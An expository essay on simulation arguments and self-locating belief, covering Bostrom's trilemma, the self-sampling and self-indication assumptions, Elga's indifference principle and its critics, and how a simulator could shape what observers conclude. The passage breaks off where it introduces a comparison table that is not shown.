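# Reasoning from observations that a simulator may have produced or timed

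## Simulation arguments and reasoning from one's own existence

Simulation arguments concern how likely it is that our world is a computer simulation run by some other civilisation. They belong to anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may conclude from the fact that they exist and have the experiences they have. People who reason this way treat their own observations as a sample from a larger population of observers, and that sample may be unrepresentative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) opens *Anthropic Bias* with the example of a hundred fish caught in a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch shows nothing about smaller fish if the net cannot hold them. A simulator, meaning whoever runs a simulation that contains conscious observers, can determine which observers exist in the simulation as well as bias the sample.

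Only about two hundred of the world's eight billion people are heads of government. A leader who notices this might simply be lucky, or simulators might find world leaders more interesting than other people and save computation by simulating only a handful of leading figures in enough detail to be conscious. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, allows that such a leader might have a private reason to suspect a simulation, on top of the reasons everyone has. He also calls the epistemology of such reasoning "murky".

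How much of a reason would it be? A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and Bayes' rule fixes how credences should move when evidence comes in. In the odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

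Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are rival hypotheses, $E$ is the evidence, and $P(H_1 \mid E)$ is a person's credence in $H_1$ after learning $E$. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The term "likelihood" is unfortunate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* notes, because it measures how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, not how probable the hypothesis is. If both hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

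For the politician, let $H_1$ be "I am in a simulation that favours leading figures" and $H_2$ be "I am in the base world", the world that is not itself simulated. Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against $H_1$. The chance of being a head of government is 200 in 8 billion, or 1 in 40 million, under $H_2$. Suppose it is 1 in 10 under $H_1$. The likelihood ratio is then 4 million, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of $H_1$, and the politician should be 80% confident of being in such a simulation.

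Two of those numbers are questionable. The 1 in 10 is a guess about the simulator's selection policy, the rule by which a simulator picks which observers and events to simulate and how often. The 1 in 40 million is based on population figures, but applying it to the politician means treating them as someone who could have been any of eight billion people, and it isn't obvious what justifies this.

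### Reasoning as if drawn at random

Philosophers use the term "self-locating" for beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can learn every fact in both books and still not know that he is Lingens, or which aisle he is in.

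To assign probabilities to beliefs of this kind, Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of actual observers, called your reference class. His simplest case is a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win. This holds however the prisoners came to be in their cells, so the argument does not require that they were assigned at random.

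People can also be uncertain about time, so Bostrom counts observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole lives. Under his stronger version of SSA, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random one from its reference class. Suppose a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. Whenever he wonders where he is, his credence in Room 1 should be 2/3. The result is the same whether observer-moments last five seconds or five minutes, so long as they are all the same length.

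Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rival to SSA, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The two rules give different results when the size of the population is uncertain.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates one observer, in Room 1. On tails it creates a thousand, in Rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake in a room, knowing the set-up but unable to see the number on the door. Under SSA, you start with even odds. You know only that you are an observer in this experiment, which is true of every observer on either outcome, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your credence in tails stays at 1/2. Under SIA, tails gets a thousand times the weight because it creates a thousand times as many observers, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 and your credence in tails is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

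Then the lights come on and you read "Room 1". On heads you were certain to see that. On tails only one observer in a thousand sees it. Both rules multiply their odds for tails by 1/1,000, which gives:

| Rule | Credence in tails, room unknown | Credence in tails, in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/1,001 |
| SIA | 1,000/1,001 | 1/2 |

So each rule produces an extreme credence about a fair coin at one stage or the other, and much of the dispute over the rules is about which extreme is easier to accept. Bostrom thinks SIA's is worse. He imagines physicists in the year 2100 who have two surviving theories of everything, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times more, and who are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" who holds SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since the second theory is already a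 trillion times more likely. SIA would also make anyone with any prior credence in an infinite universe certain that the universe is infinite, and Bostrom objects that nobody can settle that by reasoning alone.

But SSA also has a counterintuitive consequence for people who can create observers. Suppose Joe, the only person in the universe, builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of one in ten. Unless it outputs zero, a second machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Under SSA, with the clones in his reference class, the probability that Joe finds himself the only person so far is 1 if no clones are ever made and 1 in 10,001 if they are. The odds for zero are then 1/10 against 9/10 times 1/10,001, or about 1,111 to 1. Setting up the cloning machine has made Joe 99.9% sure of an event whose physical chance is 10%. SIA would leave his credence at 10%.

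The conclusion depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the 999 extra rooms held rocks, finding yourself in Room 1 would give you no evidence about the coin, because you could never have found yourself to be a rock. It is less clear whether the class includes chimpanzees, Neanderthals, or people who cannot follow the probability theory. Bostrom's eventual solution is to let the class vary with the observer-moment. Those who know they are in Room 1 may then count only others who know the same, in which case their credence about the coin stays at 1/2 both before and after the lights come on. This avoids the odd results without SIA, but his theory only limits the choice of reference class and does not pick a single correct one.

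### Bostrom's argument of 2003

The simulation argument applies this kind of counting to a population that may include computer-generated people. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes substrate-independence, the view in the philosophy of mind that a computer would have conscious experiences if it replicated the computations of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. He does not defend this assumption, but he uses arithmetic to argue that an advanced civilisation could run large numbers of such computers.

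He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. For a hundred billion humans living fifty years each, he puts the total needed to simulate the whole mental history of the species at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His own factors multiply out to more than ten times that, but this doesn't weaken the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs engineers have already outlined, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A "posthuman" civilisation, one that has acquired most of the technology that physics permits, could therefore run enormous numbers of "ancestor-simulations", each covering the mental history of a species like ours, on a tiny fraction of its resources.

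From this Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at the human level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations care to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all observers with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reason is a formula for $f_{sim}$, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

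$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N_I}{f_P \, f_I \, N_I + 1}$$

$f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage. $f_I$ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with the interest and the means to run them. $N_I$ is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman appears in every term of the longer version of the formula, so it cancels out.

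Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one posthuman civilisation in a hundred is interested in running simulations, and that each interested one runs a million. Out of 10,000 civilisations, 100 become posthuman and one of these runs simulations. That makes a million simulated histories against 10,000 real ones, so $f_{sim}$ is 100/101, or about 99%. With the same $N_I$, $f_{sim}$ would fall to a half only if the product of $f_P$ and $f_I$ fell to one in a million. The trilemma is that if $N_I$ is astronomical, as the computing estimates suggest, then $f_P$ is practically zero, $f_I$ is practically zero, or $f_{sim}$ is close to 1.

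Bostrom uses an indifference principle to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to your credence that you are one of them. If a fraction $x$ of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are more or less likely to be simulated than other human-type experiences, your credence that you live in a simulation should be $x$. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA with no outward signs. If you know that 30% of people carry it and you have never had a gene test, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even if the carriers differ greatly from you in other ways.

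The indifference principle is a weaker assumption than SSA because it covers only cases where we do not know which group we belong to. The Doomsday argument, by contrast, infers from our early place in human history that there will probably not be vastly more people after us. It requires reasoning as if we might have been born in any century, even though we know which one we are in. Critics still dispute whether belief should depend on the number of copies, and some doubt that evidence gathered inside a simulation could support the premises about computing power.

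The argument does not establish which of the three alternatives is true. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among them. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a later article in *Analysis*, attributes a figure of about 20% for the simulation hypothesis itself to his 2005 paper. In the FAQ he refers to a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) points out that the formula assumes civilisations that never run simulations have about as many people as the early phases of those that do. Suppose there are two civilisations. The first has ten trillion people over its whole history and dies out before becoming posthuman. The second has ten billion people before it becomes posthuman, and then runs a hundred ancestor-simulations. Since half of all civilisations became posthuman and those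 averaged a hundred simulations each, the formula puts the fraction of people who are simulated at 50/51, or 98%. But there are one trillion simulated people and slightly more than ten trillion real ones, so the actual fraction is 9%.

They offer two repairs. One adds the assumption that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, such as a million. This looks safe enough. If the simulating civilisations have had about a hundred billion people each, the assumption fails only if the others have had more than a hundred million billion each. With 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take some 100 million years, during which those civilisations would have to neither die out nor reach technological maturity.

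The other repair counts only observers who share some piece of our evidence. For example, we can rank everybody in a history by how close their birth was to the making of the first processor that ran at 1 MHz. At most one person in any history has the rank of exactly one billion, however long the history or large its population, so long-lived civilisations lose their advantage in numbers. This repair is the more interesting of the two because it replaces the vague class of "observers with human-type experiences" with something one can check about oneself. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious errors in both repairs, found while putting them into formal logic, and proves corrected versions that are much less impressive than the originals seemed.

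### Number, content and timing

In the formula, the simulator appears only as $N_I$, the number of times somebody runs the program. But a simulator can adjust at least three things, and the 2003 paper contains examples of each.

The number of observers is the obvious one, since a simulator need not simulate everybody. Bostrom mentions "me-simulations", which contain one conscious person and a crowd of "shadow-people" simulated just well enough to fool that person. He warns against hastily concluding that one lives in a me-simulation, because there would have to be about a hundred billion times as many of them as ancestor-simulations before they contained most simulated persons. It is also unclear how much less computation shadow-people would need than conscious people. For the head of government, though, the whole 80% depended on a policy of not simulating everybody.

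Content is what the simulated observers see, remember and believe. Simulating every particle in the universe is infeasible, so Bostrom supposes that the simulator leaves out the inside of the Earth, compresses the distant stars, and fills in microscopic detail only when someone is about to observe it. He also considers simulators who skip parts of people's lives and supply false memories of them, and notes that all past suffering might then be an illusion. He calls this solution to the problem of evil farfetched, and nobody in pain could entertain it.

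Clocks in a simulated world show inside time, clocks in the simulators' world show host time, and the two can pass at different rates. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom considers two similar minds running on two computers and finds it plausible that the one on the faster computer has more observer-moments per second of host time. A simulator can also skip a stretch of inside time, or go back and run it again.

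In 2003, Bostrom considered the possibility that scientists using microscopes might eventually notice an error in the simulation. He replied that the simulator could track what every human brain believes, and so would know when more detail was needed. If an error occurred anyway, the simulator could "edit the states of any brains that have become aware of an anomaly", or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation to avoid the problem. The FAQ repeats both remedies in 2025, with the rerun now starting from a save point.

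Bostrom introduces rerunning part of a simulation as routine maintenance, but a single rerun changes the number, content and timing of observations. For example, if a physicist sees an impossible reading at noon, the simulator could go back ten seconds and run them again with the reading corrected. Those ten seconds of the physicist's life would then have happened twice, so there would be more observer-moments than the laboratory clock suggests. The physicist would remember a reading that the simulator chose, and twenty seconds of computation would have gone into ten seconds of time inside the simulation.

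It also makes a career without impossible readings weak evidence that the physicist lives in the base world. Such a record is expected both in the base world and in a simulation whose simulator removes every blemish, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

Bostrom's point was that convincing simulations would be feasible, and he did not draw sceptical conclusions from this. He ends the paper by saying that the consequences of living in a simulation are "not all that radical", and that the best guide to how the simulators have set up our world is still the ordinary empirical study of it. That advice is reasonable if the simulators step in only to hide the occasional glitch, because almost everything people observe would still reflect how their world regularly works. It is much less reliable if the simulators choose what people see for some other purpose, or arrange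 for most observers to live at one moment of history.

Bostrom and Kulczycki come close to this second worry in a note to their 2011 paper. Suppose we had reason to think that every civilisation that runs ancestor-simulations starts within a year of building its first 1 MHz processor, and that it shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants have not caught up within a few years of simulated time. We built our first such processor decades ago and still cannot simulate our ancestors, so the current date would be evidence against our living in a simulation. They know of no reason to believe that simulators follow this policy. But if simulators mostly simulated the decades just before a civilisation learns to run simulations, the same date would be evidence that we live in one.

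## Whether belief should follow the number of copies

Suppose a person knows that, while they sleep, a simulator will scan them, make N copies with all their memories, and have everyone wake in what looks like the same bedroom. If belief should follow the number of copies, anyone who wakes should have confidence N/(N+1) that they are a copy, which is 50% for one copy and about 99.9% for a thousand.

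Under Bostrom's indifference principle, belief should follow the number of copies, but his junk DNA example supports this only by analogy. The philosopher Adam Elga argues for it step by step in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

### Elga's argument for indifference

Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match his at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he ought to surrender.

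Dr. Evil might object that he remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, so he must be the original. Elga answers with a simpler case. O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't infer the time from this, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his childhood memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can't use them to show that he is Dr. Evil, because Dup has the same memories.

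Elga states the principle in terms of centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in states they cannot tell apart. Indifference is the claim that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to give equal credence to your ordinary life and to a world in which you are a brain in a vat with the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd. So the principle applies to people who are confident that their duplicates exist, not to those who merely imagine them.

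The argument is about a man named Al. Researchers duplicate him overnight, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. He then makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

1. Al's credence in heads should be 10%. He knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
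2. If he found out that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the duplication goes the same way however the coin lands.
3. If he found out that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

Let $p$ be Al's credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is $0.1p$, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is $0.9(1-p)$. The third claim then requires

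$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)} = 0.1$$

and the only solution is $p = 1/2$. The same reasoning works for any pair of duplicates, so someone with N copies should spread their credence evenly over N + 1 people.

Only the third claim is controversial, and Elga defends it with another variation. This time the researchers let Al wake if the coin lands heads and the duplicate wake if it lands tails, and they put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes knows "either I am Al and it was heads, or I am the duplicate and it was tails", but has no more evidence about the toss than Al had the night before, so their credence in heads should be 10%. If Al should instead trust his memories, whoever wakes will be sure of being Al, and therefore sure that the coin landed heads. Al can predict this before he falls asleep, so trusting his memories is a bad policy, because it guarantees certainty in an outcome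 with a 10% chance.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Al should simply trust his memories. But given the first two claims, the third is mathematically equivalent to the conclusion. Someone who is 90% confident that he is Al will say that the information in claim 3 should raise his credence in heads to 50%, and the algebra does not show that he is wrong. The argument against him depends on the coma case, which differs from the original case in that only one person wakes. To connect the two cases, Elga has both people wake and puts one into a coma five minutes later, then shrinks the delay to nothing.

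### Whether a copy and a human have the same evidence

Elga's principle covers only exact duplicates, while Bostrom's covers everyone with human-type experiences. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argues that no plausible version of Bostrom's principle supports the conclusion that we are probably simulated.

One of Weatherson's arguments uses an invented property. Rat is perfectly rational and knows that 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and listening to Go-Betweens bootlegs in a rocking chair, and she is practically certain that nobody else has had quite that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Almost nobody has had it, so about 90% of people are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is one. If her credences should match these fractions,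 she should be about 90% confident that she is simulated and about 90% confident that she is a suman, and therefore at least 80% confident that she is both. But a simulated suman has not had the experience, so Rat would have to be at least 80% confident that she never had it, even though she knows that she did.

The contradiction disappears if we count only people who share Rat's evidence. If a simulator runs a thousand copies of Rat, all of whom have had the toe experience, then the sumans among Rat and the copies are exactly the humans. The example therefore damages Bostrom's broad principle much more than Elga's. This reply is better than objecting that "suman" is a silly property and "simulated" a sensible one. Weatherson answers that objection by arguing that no purely formal rule separates the two, since one can just as well define "simulated" in terms of "suman".

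Weatherson's other main objection applies to both. Indifference assumes that a human and a simulated person with the same experiences have the same evidence, which some philosophers deny. On their view, someone who sees a dagger has its presence as evidence, but someone who hallucinates one does not, even if neither can tell the difference. Other philosophers, following W. V. O. Quine, hold that evidence consists in the stimulation of one's sense organs, which a simulated person doesn't have. If either view is right, a human can have evidence that rules out being simulated. Weatherson also points out that even if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, having no reason to think our experiences more likely for humans than for simulated people is different from having a reason to think them equally likely. He concludes that it is permissible to be very confident that one is human while knowing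 that most people like oneself are not.

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, defends a version of the simulation argument and treats this as the most interesting objection to it. Take the fact that the universe is over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. A person in the base world would ordinarily be said to know this, while most simulated people would probably live in small worlds that merely look vast. So the base-world person seems to have evidence that the simulated people lack. (Eyes are a weaker example. Thomas notes a reply from Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers that in a rich enough simulation the word "eyeballs" refers to whatever people there see with, so having eyeballs is no evidence either way.)

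Thomas sketches three replies without committing to any of them. The first is that evidence consists only of how things appear, which is the same for both people. The second is that evidence is knowledge, but the base-world person does not know that the universe is vast, because people with such appearances are so likely to be wrong. The third is that this person does know it, but is so poorly placed to tell that they know it that it may be reasonable to set the knowledge aside.

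The last reply suits deliberate copying best. Dr. Evil may know he is on the moon until the message comes. After reading it, he also knows that someone with the same memories is just as convinced and is wrong. If he stays certain, he is relying on evidence that Dup lacks, though he cannot tell his own situation from Dup's. Philosophers who think evidence depends on the outside world can accept this, and Weatherson is right that Elga has not refuted them. But someone trying to find out whether they are the original cannot use the advice "be certain if you are the original".

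### Colours, infinities and missing odds

*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) returns to the principle in Elga's more careful form. Some of its objections can be met by repairing the principle. For instance, Dr. Evil puts a thousand Dakotas in numbered cells whose colours change, in steps too small to see, from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. Each Dakota's experience is indistinguishable from her neighbour's, so indifference seems to require equal credence in being Dakota 0, whose cell is green, and Dakota 500, whose cell is red. Weatherson accepts a simple fix, which is to call two predicaments similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same predicaments.

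Infinite copying is harder to deal with. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many Morgans, with a serial number on each one's leg in invisible ink, indifference requires each Morgan to give every number the same credence, which can only be zero. Yet she is certain that she has some number, so her credences break the rule of countable additivity, by which the credence that one of a list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of the credences in each, even if the list is endless. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected that rule, partly because it forbids spreading credence evenly over the whole numbers, and defenders of indifference can reject it too. They can also point out that a simulator with a finite computer will never make infinitely many copies. Weatherson maintains that the argument also works with merely potential infinities, but does not consider it decisive.

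Weatherson's more basic complaint is that indifference principles assign definite odds without justifying them. He distinguishes risk, such as betting on a die known to be fair, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for any particular odds. He takes uncertainty to be our default state and thinks that moving from it to definite odds requires justification. Elga could answer that he has provided that justification, because his argument starts from a coin with a known chance. But suppose Al has no definite credence in being Al. When he learns that he is either Al with heads or the duplicate with tails, it is natural to say that his credence in heads becomes indefinite too. That contradicts the third claim, so the dispute again depends on the coma case.

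### Freak observers

In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations should occasionally assemble a conscious brain with false memories of a life on a planet. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and philosophers call them freak observers. In some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary people. Lyle Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, points out that an argument with the same structure as the simulation argument would show that we are freak observers. The two conclusions conflict, since a person can't be both a program on somebody's computer and a chance fluctuation. Crawford rejects the reasoning that leads to both, and holds that evidence that simulated people or freak observers exist is no reason to think that one is among them.

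The parallel shows that there is more than one population to count, and that the size of a population doesn't establish that we belong to it. But Crawford's second point looks too strong if it covers exact copies. If you find a server running a thousand simulated medieval monks, you have no reason to think you are one of them. But if it is running a thousand people who have your memories and have all just found such a server, you do have reason to think you are one of those people. Thomas agrees with Crawford that finding simulations would hardly make it likely that one lives in them, but notes that duplicates of oneself complicate matters.

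Elga recalls a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. This seems to give him a reason to wonder whether he is one of those brains.

### Beliefs about which copy one is as a form of caring

Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further than Weatherson and argues that no credence about which copy one is can be more rational than another, as long as the credences obey the probability rules. She distinguishes superficial from pure self-locating uncertainty. Somebody who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because the time they woke is an ordinary fact, fixed by biology, that anyone else could investigate. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure, because everyone else can know all there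 is to know about Dr. Evil and Dup, and no physical process put "him" into one body or the other, so there are no chances for his credence to match.

Defenders of indifference often appeal to how many people in a group would win their bets, as Bostrom does with the prisoners in his dungeon. Adlam asks why a prisoner should care about the others' winnings. She shows that even people who cannot tell themselves apart have options other than maximising the total. Suppose five comatose copies replace you and are randomly given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year the staff feed each copy in proportion to its number. On waking, before they can notice their weight, the copies bet on which number they have. They should bet on 1 if you care about all five equally, since two of them will win, but on 10 if you care about them in proportion to their mass.

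In general, if $c_i$ is how much you care about the winnings of copy $i$, you should bet as if your credence in being that copy were

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Your goal fixes your credences about which copy you are without any investigation, whereas deciding to maximise your winnings on a biased coin doesn't tell you how often it lands heads. Adlam infers that these credences only encode how much you care about each copy. On this view, the simulation argument should conclude only that, if you care equally about all your copies, you should think you are probably simulated.

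An obvious reply is that a bet need not match a belief, since a copy can bet on 10 for the sake of her heaviest sister without thinking that she is that sister. Adlam answers that aiming at truth instead of money does not help, because somebody still has to say whose true beliefs count. She allows that there might be a duty to count every observer equally, but it would have to be a basic principle of rationality, since no experiment could support it. She doubts that indifference is such a principle, because even for ordinary events its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

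Adlam's view could undermine some ordinary scientific reasoning. In *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, Mike Schneider and Ken Olum (2013) imagine that the Higgs boson does not exist, but that millions of copies of the physicists who looked for it are spread across a multiverse. About one team in a million will see convincing evidence of it by luck. If our physicists should regard themselves as typical, they can dismiss the worry that they are such a team. If credences of this kind are optional, nothing requires them to dismiss it. Adlam accepts that some reasoning about multiverses may have to be given up, and it is hard to say how much ordinary science would also have to be given up if the universe turned out to be that large.

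### When someone can add members to the reference class

You can use indifference to divide your credence among copies you know to exist. If you don't know how many there are, you need a rule such as the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA), and SSA also requires you to choose a reference class.

Suppose a simulator tosses a fair coin and makes one exact copy of you on heads or a thousand on tails. You wake up knowing this but not how the coin landed. If your reference class contains only people in exactly your state, everyone in it has your experience whether the coin landed heads or tails, so under SSA your credence in tails stays at 1/2. If the class also includes everyone else on Earth, then 2 people out of about 8 billion have your experience on heads, and 1,001 do on tails. Your experience is then about 500 times likelier on tails, so under SSA your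 credence in tails should be 99.8%.

Now suppose the simulator copies the whole Earth each time instead of just you. One person in 8 billion has your experience on either outcome, so with the same inclusive reference class your credence falls back to 1/2. The two cases differ only in whether other people are copied too, and you could never mistake any of them for yourself.

The choice of reference class matters more when somebody can add observers to it. A simulator can choose the outcome they want people to believe in and create observers to support it, whereas in a natural population nobody controls which wrong answer a badly chosen class gives. This becomes easier when it takes fewer resources to create something that counts as an observer.

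A cautious response is to include in the class only people you cannot distinguish from yourself. Schneider and Olum argue that even this class contains members nobody would want to include. They begin with simulations that most participants in this debate would accept. If a computer will copy your brain tonight, then tomorrow you should put the odds that you are the copy at 1 to 1. If it will make a hundred copies, you should put the odds that you are a copy at 100 to 1.

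If duplicates count separately, a simulation on a computer that performs every calculation twice for reliability might count as two people. Schneider and Olum show that the alternative, counting identical simulations as one, is worse. In their example, there are ten groups of a hundred identical simulations, and each group bets on a different horse. After the race, the program makes a tiny, unnoticeable change to each of the hundred winners, so that no two are identical. The winners now count as a hundred people and the losers still count as nine, so each person's credence that they have won jumps from 1/10 to 100/109 before they hear the result. Schneider and Olum conclude that duplicates must count separately.

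They then consider a second computer that calculates nothing and just copies each state of the simulated brain from the first. One might exclude it because its states don't cause one another. But suppose it copies each state and then calculates it, storing a result identical to what is already in memory. It seems odd that this pointless step should create a person. If the copying computer counts, a computer that reads the states from a magnetic tape seems to count too, and then perhaps the tape itself. A compressed tape should be as good as an uncompressed one. Since a fixed program generates the states in order, one can compress the sequence to the integers 1, 2, 3, etc. It is then unclear why the numbers would need to be written down anywhere.

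Most people will feel that the argument went wrong at some step before the tape, and a theory of consciousness might one day identify that step. But without such a theory, it seems a simulator could add a million members to your reference class by duplicating a file.

### Conditioning on everything

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes reasoning without reference classes. In his method, you take account of everything you know, including every detail of your memories, but treat it only as the information that someone with those memories exists, ignoring the fact that you are that person.

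In his example, you join an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Everyone flips a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that some subject got that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9%. But you also know that the subject who got it has your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding. Each additional subject adds another tiny chance that such a person would take part, so the probability of $n$ subjects is proportional to $n$, and the probability of 20 subjects rises to 9.5%.

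Weighting each hypothesis by the number of people who would have your evidence if it were true usually agrees with combining the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the size of the reference class, and SSA multiplies it by the fraction of the class who have your evidence. The size cancels out, leaving the number of people with your evidence.

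Neal also tests SSA against the principle that two friends who have shared all their information should agree, and SSA can fail. Suppose there are ten humans and, with equal prior odds, either ten or a thousand simulated people. As many humans as possible get a simulated pen pal. Every human gets one in either case, so a human learns nothing from it about the number of simulated people. A simulated person is certain to be chosen if there are ten of them, but has only a 1% chance if there are a thousand. If each friend uses SSA with only their own kind in the reference class, the human thinks the odds are even, while the simulated friend thinks they are 100 to 1 in favour of ten. If both kinds are in the class, the friends agree on 50.5 to 1. If they combine SSA and SIA, they agree on even odds, whether or not each counts only their own kind.

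Exact copies are a problem for Neal's method, however, because he restricts it to universes that probably don't contain two people with exactly the same memories, and a simulator may deliberately create such people. In the coin example, somebody with your memories is sure to exist whether there is one copy or a thousand, so your credence in tails stays at 1/2. But if each room also displays a different long random number, the chance that somebody would see your number is about 500 times greater on tails, and your credence rises to 99.8%. A meaningless number shouldn't matter that much. The method also can't be used to calculate how likely you are to be a copy, because it ignores which person you are.

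Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, restore the missing part. Under their "full indexical conditioning", the data are that Alice, described in complete detail, exists *and* that she is the one selected from among all observers:

$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{exists})$$

The first factor is Neal's and the second resembles SSA. For instance, if Alice is Welsh and compares Wales with the United States, the first factor is proportional to the population of Wales and the second is one over the combined population, so their product is proportional to Wales's share of the combined population. If Alice had no other information and began with no view about that share, she would raise her credence that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4.

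Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. If Alice includes everyone in the United Kingdom and North America in hers, her evidence also bears on what share of that larger population is British, but it supports the same conclusions about what share of the British are Welsh. Brewer and colleagues give intuitive arguments for this and leave a formal theory for later.

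The coin example partly supports their method. Your credence in tails is 99.8% whether you include everyone now on Earth or everyone who has ever lived. But their result concerns proportions, and a simulator can change those too. Copying the whole Earth still brings your credence back to 1/2. Their method clarifies what the evidence is about, but it doesn't prevent someone from manipulating the evidence.

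### Induction instead of counting

McQueen and Müller, who disagree with each other, wrote *Realism about the external world* (2026) together. The paper begins with someone who is about to be scanned and simulated many times and wants to know whether to expect to wake up as a simulation. Physics describes one person now and several later, but gives no probability of becoming any one of them.

Müller answers with a theory called Algorithmic Idealism, in which you are a pattern of information not located in any particular body. The question "am I the original or a copy?" therefore has no answer, just as the number five isn't the fingers of one hand rather than the other. You can still ask what you will experience next, and the theory assigns higher probability to futures that a shorter computer program could generate from your present state. These tend to be futures in which things continue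 as normal. Müller argues that you should expect an ordinary next moment however many Boltzmann brains share your current state, since the theory gives low probability to the chaos that would follow for them.

McQueen, the realist, asks what these probabilities are probabilities *of*. If selves jump from one pattern to another, there is a definite number of them after all, and some of the people around us may have no self. If selves are only bundles of connected states, something has to connect those states, and Müller has given up the physical world that would normally do so. Müller replies that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. Both agree that more work is needed on what the probabilities mean and on how people should form expectations when they are aware of only part of their own state.

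McQueen and Müller show that someone can reject counting copies without concluding, as Adlam does, that any credence is acceptable. But the reply about Boltzmann brains depends on the brains having chaotic futures. A simulator can give a thousand copies an orderly future, and the theory is much less reassuring in that case.

The table compares the positions in two situations. In the first, you know whether the simulator has made one exact copy of you or a thousand. In the second, the number depends on a fair coin toss, and you don't know the result.

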